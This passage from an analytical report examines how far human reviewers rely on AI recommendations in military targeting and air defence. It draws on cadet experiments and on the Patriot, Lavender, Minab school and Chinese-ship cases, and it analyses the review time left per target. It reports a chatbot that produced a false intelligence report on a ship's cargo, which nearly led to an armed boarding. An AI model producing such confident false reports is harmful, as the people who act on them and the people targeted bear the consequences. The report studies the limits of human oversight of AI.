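| Rifle, clear footage | 94% | 87% to 97% |
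| Camera, clear footage | 32% | 17% to 52% |
| Rifle, blurred footage | 87% | 74% to 97% |
| Camera, blurred footage | 20% | 9% to 51% |

A correct label could thus have raised the share of trainees who spared the person with the camera from 32% to 52%, or from 20% to 51% in blurred footage, without the difference being statistically significant. It could also have made their decisions somewhat worse. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cautiously suggest that such tools may have "no effect to speak of" in circumstances like these, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

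Their model also gives a label the same effect in log-odds whatever the stranger is carrying. People probably need more help with an oddly shaped camera than with a rifle. If labels helped only with the camera, the model would have averaged that benefit with zero benefit for the rifle.

The trainees were given no deadline, but any who hadn't clicked by the end of the clip had in effect held fire, whether they had decided to or not. The stranger produced the rifle or camera in the last part of the clip, so trainees may have had far less than 20 seconds to compare the object with its label. Even so, some found the pace too slow and felt no urgency. The researchers suspect that more urgency would have made the trainees rely more on the labels. They could test this by showing the same clips at different speeds or cutting them at different points.

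### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The aircraft task at West Point provides the clearest comparison between soldiers and civilians. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young civilians did, but that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for civilians. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more open to good advice.

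This second finding may result from how the researchers classified responses. They counted switching to the AI's advice as following it, and not switching as rejecting it. A participant who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The published totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, roughly match the number of easier rounds in which participants received AI advice, so the totals apparently include these agreements.

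A rough correction is possible. The design made right and wrong advice equally likely, which implies about 258 trials of each kind for the cadets. They didn't switch in 229 of the trials with right advice, which leaves 29 switches. In practice rounds they were wrong 23% of the time. At that rate, they would have made about 59 mistakes in the 258 trials and corrected about half of them. The same calculation for the other cases gives these estimates:

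| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Own mistakes corrected after right advice (RAIR) | About 50% | About 20% |
| Own right answers kept after wrong advice (RSR) | About 90% | About 65% |

The first cadet figure is especially uncertain. It could be anywhere from about 30% to 65%, depending on how the random assignment split the trials, and people may have been less accurate under a time limit than in practice. If the estimates are roughly right, though, the cadets were better than the civilians at telling good advice from bad, not just more stubborn. That is a more favourable result than the one Kahn and colleagues report.

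### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues didn't train anyone or compare cadets with different amounts of training, and they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the cadets' performance. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless credits training in its headline. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One only that such training could be effective, and that the cadets' own training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

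Cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on knowledge of AI, but the results count against the simplest version of the training explanation, that this knowledge protected them from wrong advice. If it had, better-informed participants within each group should also have followed less wrong advice. In the researchers' model, only membership in the West Point group predicted who followed wrong advice. Attitudes to AI and a combined index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI did not.

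Several other differences could account for the gap. West Point selects its students, and the 45% of invited cadets who took part earned a small amount of course credit. The cadets answered three years after the civilians, when the public had seen more AI mistakes. They were also more sceptical of AI. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, whereas among civilians those who agreed were ahead by 27 points. The cadets' scepticism may have come from their training or from the later date.

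To test whether learning how AI systems fail helps cadets judge AI advice, an army could randomly assign them to a course on those failures or to another course of the same length. It could then measure how often each group accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice. Both measures are necessary because a course that only made cadets suspicious would lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more right advice. The Australian experiments contain some relevant data, since 31 of the first 54 participants and 9 of the other 27 had completed a course in military ethics. However, the researchers did not include the course in their models, and a comparison would be weak evidence unless the students who took it were otherwise similar to the rest.

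### Serving soldiers who distrust the AI

Most of these participants had never been in combat, so the Israeli study *Black Box Warfare* is a useful complement. It was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, and Schneier discussed it that August. The study found that military personnel were warier of an AI system than of human intelligence officers.

The West Point cadets, by contrast, treated AI and human advisers almost alike. Tossell and colleagues also found no difference, though their sample was small. The stakes may explain why the West Point and Israeli results differ, since the Israeli participants were most reluctant when a strike would harm many civilians, and no civilians were at risk in the aircraft task. The cadets also knew how thoroughly their adviser had been tested, so they had less need to judge it by whether it was an AI or a human.

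More detailed information closed the gap, an effect the Israeli researchers describe as more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. That would be an improvement if people approved more justified strikes without approving more unjustified ones. In the pooled vehicle-tasking experiments, however, extra information made people accept more correct advice without helping them reject wrong advice. Shereshevsky calls for research on the conditions under which reliance on AI rises or falls, and the cadet studies suggest what some of them may be.

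### Why advice moved some cadets and not others

| Study | What the AI or adviser provided | What participants could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian cadets | Input on whether to attack | No agreed answer in moral trials | Moral choices moved with the AI |
| Tossell and colleagues | Recommendation on whose lives to save | The number of deaths | About half changed their choice |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Label on an object | The object itself, on film | No significant effect |
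| Kahn and colleagues | Identity of an aircraft | Its shape, against a guide | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice |

Advice had more influence in the two studies where values conflicted. An officer who isn't sure whether an object is a rifle can look again and will often catch a wrong label. A second look doesn't settle how many soldiers' lives are worth one civilian's, so the officer has less evidence to check a recommendation against.

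But cadets may have given way because they couldn't settle the question by themselves, rather than because their values conflicted. Holbrook and colleagues' participants couldn't settle theirs either, since it was purely factual but they had no way to check the answer, and they gave way more often than any of the cadets. The same cause would also explain why cadets with a firm rule about civilians ignored the robot, since the rule had already settled the question for them.

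The studies also differ in the form of the advice. Someone given a label must still decide what it means that this person has a rifle, whereas the advice "attack" can replace the whole judgment. No study here separates the effect of the advice's form from that of the evidence's clarity. An experimenter could do so by showing the Australian clips, clear and blurred, to some trainees with a label and to others with a recommendation to shoot or hold fire.

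Whether civilian results apply to soldiers probably depends on the task. Civilian experiments are likely to exaggerate how often soldiers will accept bad advice when they can check a fact and have practised doing so. The two-thirds reversal rate from the drone task is a particularly poor guide to such cases. There is less reason to expect military training to protect people from bad advice in moral choices. Cadets shifted toward the advice at least as readily as Wolff's participants did, and none of these studies tested experienced commanders on a proportionality decision.

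A deadline could weaken soldiers' advantage in factual tasks. They seem to resist wrong advice by comparing it with what they can see, and an officer with four seconds may not have time to do that. Soldiers have less resistance to lose in moral choices, because many cadets changed their minds even without a deadline.

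## Strike and air-defence decisions in real operations

Real operations involve experienced commanders, long shifts and real deaths, which experiments on cadets leave out, but it is hard to isolate the effect of a deadline in them. An officer may approve a bad recommendation because there are only seconds to decide, because hundreds of other cases are waiting, or because superiors expect approval. More time per case would help with the short deadline, and more staff or fewer targets would help with the backlog, but none of these would do much about pressure from superiors.

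### Patriot crews with about a minute

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery uses radar and software to classify objects in the air as threats, and its crew can fire on that basis.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, found that the software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for this label were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The air-defence crew's equipment sent a signal requesting that the aircraft identify itself as friendly, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

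The board attributed the error only partly to the short time available. It also criticised the rules for firing and the crew's training, which had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

The board thought that waiting would have helped, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Patriot crew would then have had new evidence, whereas experiments that give participants fifteen seconds instead of four only give them longer to think about the same evidence. But waiting could have killed the crew if the object had been a missile.

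The 2005 report on Patriot performance by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board put more weight on how the army used the system. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles and allied aircraft flew a great many missions. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system.

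Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, writes that Patriot crews trusted the automated classification over contradicting human observations, and blames a combination of tempo, interface and organisational pressure. The British findings on the Tornado shootdown suggest a somewhat different problem, since the Patriot crew had little information that contradicted the label. If so, the crew might still have fired even if they had thought hard for the whole minute.

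Hurried crews can also rely too little on computers. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Relying more on the computers might have prevented the shootdown.

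### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported the best-known figure for review time in an April 2024 *+972 Magazine* article on Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to select targets.

One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and a female target had to be a mistake. The officer said he had "zero added-value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval. The sources said the army checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand, found Lavender right in about 90% of cases, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining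 the underlying intelligence.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers don't always follow directives. But only a few sources spoke about the system, and outsiders can't check whether 20 seconds was typical.

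If the figure of 20 seconds per target is right, a deadline probably doesn't explain it. Checking fifty targets at that rate takes about 17 minutes, so an officer with a full shift could have spent much longer on each one, unless other duties filled the day. The sources also described superiors who kept demanding more targets. An officer who believes the army has already accepted a 10% error rate, and who gets no credit for rejecting a target, has little reason to check each one for longer, even without a time limit.

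The case is therefore stronger evidence about expectations than about time. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) says overreliance may have contributed to civilian deaths in this case. That is plausible, but to confirm it we would need to know how many of the wrongly listed people an officer would have rejected after examining the intelligence without Lavender's rating.

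Abraham reported that before the war, the army had treated only senior commanders as individual targets of this kind, after lengthy verification. This allows only a rough comparison with wartime practice, because the number of targets, the standard of proof and the number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept all changed along with the software.

### A thousand targets in a day

With the help of the Maven Smart System, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that the total had reached 13,000 after one month. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture, and proposed which unit should strike a target and how.

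A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff work in parallel and can spend longer on each. Reviewing each strike for half an hour would take 500 hours of work, which 42 people could do in a 12-hour shift. Staff can also review fixed targets weeks in advance. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, but he did not say how much time they have.

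On the first day, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other counts run up to about 175. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that the building had been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until a wall separated it between 2013 and 2016.

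Press reports offer three explanations:

- **Outdated intelligence:** officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, reportedly drew up the coordinates from old data that still labelled the building as military. According to Just Security, they did not check the data against current images.
- **Ignored warnings:** an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the targeting staff missed the note because their systems were not connected, as The Decoder relates from the *Los Angeles Times*.
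- **Over-reliance on AI:** officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that staff had depended too much on Maven, and that staffing cuts and old imagery also contributed, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In the first weeks after the strike, anonymous officials told *The New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, that person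 may still have relied on the software.

The three explanations could all be true. Old data could explain why the recommendation was wrong, the missed note why nobody corrected the data, and over-reliance why nobody caught the mistake before the launch. But they differ on whether a person would have done better without Maven. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. If they would have approved the strike from the same file without Maven, following its recommendation was not over-reliance in the strict sense. But if analysts working without Maven would have compared old satellite images with newer ones, which showed new walls and a separate entrance, using the software removed a check that would probably have saved the school.

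A short deadline also seems unlikely to have caused the error. The school was a fixed building and the United States chose when to start the war, so there was time to check the site in the preceding weeks or years. Workload is a more likely cause. According to *The Washington Post*'s reporting in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, staff had added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the attack.

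Conditions at the Pentagon may also have contributed to the strike. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply reduced the Pentagon office for preventing civilian deaths, and that he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike can't be called a blameless mistake, because the military has to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

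The Pentagon's inquiry could answer some of these questions. It began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

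### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. An analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had produced it with AI, and discovered the mistake. This account is based on the passages of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

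CNN relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It isn't publicly known what made the officials look again.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has reported how much time the analyst had or what else there was to check. But the officers who prepared the boarding may not have known that a chatbot was involved. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), which retells CNN's story, adds that the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. If so, the officers trusted what looked like a colleague's vetted work, and being wary of AI would not have helped them.

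The officials had time for a late check because a ship takes hours or days to cross a sea, so they could look again without losing it. The check worked, but one made when the planes are already in the air is a poor safeguard. On a busier day, the officials could plausibly have accepted the same report.

### Why none of the cases isolates the deadline

| Case | Time per decision | Workload | Expectation of approval |
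|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | About a minute | Few hostile missiles, many friendly aircraft | Operators trained to trust the software |
| Gaza | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Dozens of targets a day | Superiors demanding more targets |
| Minab | Unknown, but the site was known for years | Over 1,000 targets in a day | Pressure for speed, fewer staff for civilian protection |
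| Chinese ship | Unknown for the analyst | Unknown | A push to use AI widely |

Only the Patriot crew clearly faced a short deadline imposed from outside. But the army's training also encouraged the crew to rely on the system's advice, so we can't tell how much of their reliance came from training and how much from time pressure.

Measuring the effect of the deadline would require a comparison with similar reviewers who judged similar recommendations with more time. Armed forces could look for this evidence by comparing quick and slow approvals in their own records. But reviewers presumably take longer on hard cases, so slow approvals might contain more mistakes even if extra time helps.

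One would also need to know what reviewers would have decided without the advice, but a strike log normally contains only the final decision. A targeting cell could find out by having a second officer judge a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation.

Another problem is how these cases were selected. We know about Minab and the Tornado because people died, and about the ship because someone told CNN. If a cell's staff received 50 wrong recommendations and rejected 45, the public would hear about the other five at most. Outsiders could not distinguish that cell from one that received five wrong recommendations and accepted them all.

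The nearest thing to a comparison group comes from Somalia, where Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared US strikes before and after the military introduced early versions of Maven. Civilian harm rose, and he found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against confident claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes, the commanders and the rules may have changed over the same period. The comparison also covers the whole system, so it can't isolate the effect of review time.

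Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without such checks, an army can't know if its tools are making things better or worse. The checks are also needed to study the effect of deadlines, since nobody can relate review time to mistakes without knowing which strikes were mistakes.

### Whether AI frees time for review

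The critics at the congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough. Potapov (2026), summarising Oliverio's article on the hearing for the Russian news site Lenta.ru, says the test is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. The decisions described in the Gaza account would fail on all three counts if the account is accurate, and Minab would fail at least on information.

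*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) calls for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after an AI-supported strike gravely harms civilians. Because the rule would apply only after the harm, it would not give officers more time to decide before that strike, but it might produce the records that are now missing.

The opposing argument is that AI gives people more time to think. Staff used to spend hours or days gathering images, matching weapons to targets and writing up plans, and Semafor reports that Maven reduces this to minutes. An officer could use the saved time for the question that needs judgment. Talbert worries about speed but describes US Air Force tests of tools that shorten the process while drawing attention to the right cues. Talbert wants more of them, with machines "compressing complexity so that humans can think".

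Whether the saved time goes into review depends on how many targets the commander asks for:

Review time per target = total staff time ÷ number of targets − preparation time per target

In an example with invented figures, a cell of 11 people works ten hours each, or 6,600 minutes in all, and AI cuts preparation from four hours to six minutes.

| | Targets per day | Preparation per target | Review per target |
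|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 22 | 240 minutes | 60 minutes |
| With AI, same number of targets | 22 | 6 minutes | 294 minutes |
| With AI, same review time | 100 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| With AI, as many targets as possible | 550 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

Both sides can therefore be right about the technology, because the same software allows nearly five hours of review or only six minutes. A commander could also choose 100 targets and keep the old standard of review.

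The Iran campaign looks more like the last row than the second. Feldstein says militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) adds that seeing farther and hitting faster gives an organisation more information to process, which would use up some of the savings. There can be good reasons for a fast start, such as destroying missile launchers before the enemy uses them, but they hardly apply to a building that has stood in the same place for more than ten years.

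More review time also wouldn't solve what Talbert calls the triage trap, which he distinguishes from automation bias. In this trap, the software shows the commander only one option and filters out the rest. A commander with an hour can study that option thoroughly and never learn of the alternatives.

Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir has changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Software that flags a ten-year-old image could well have saved the school. But if the second check draws on the same outdated database as the first, it will repeat the error, and an officer who hears that the AI has checked the target twice may see even less reason to check it personally.
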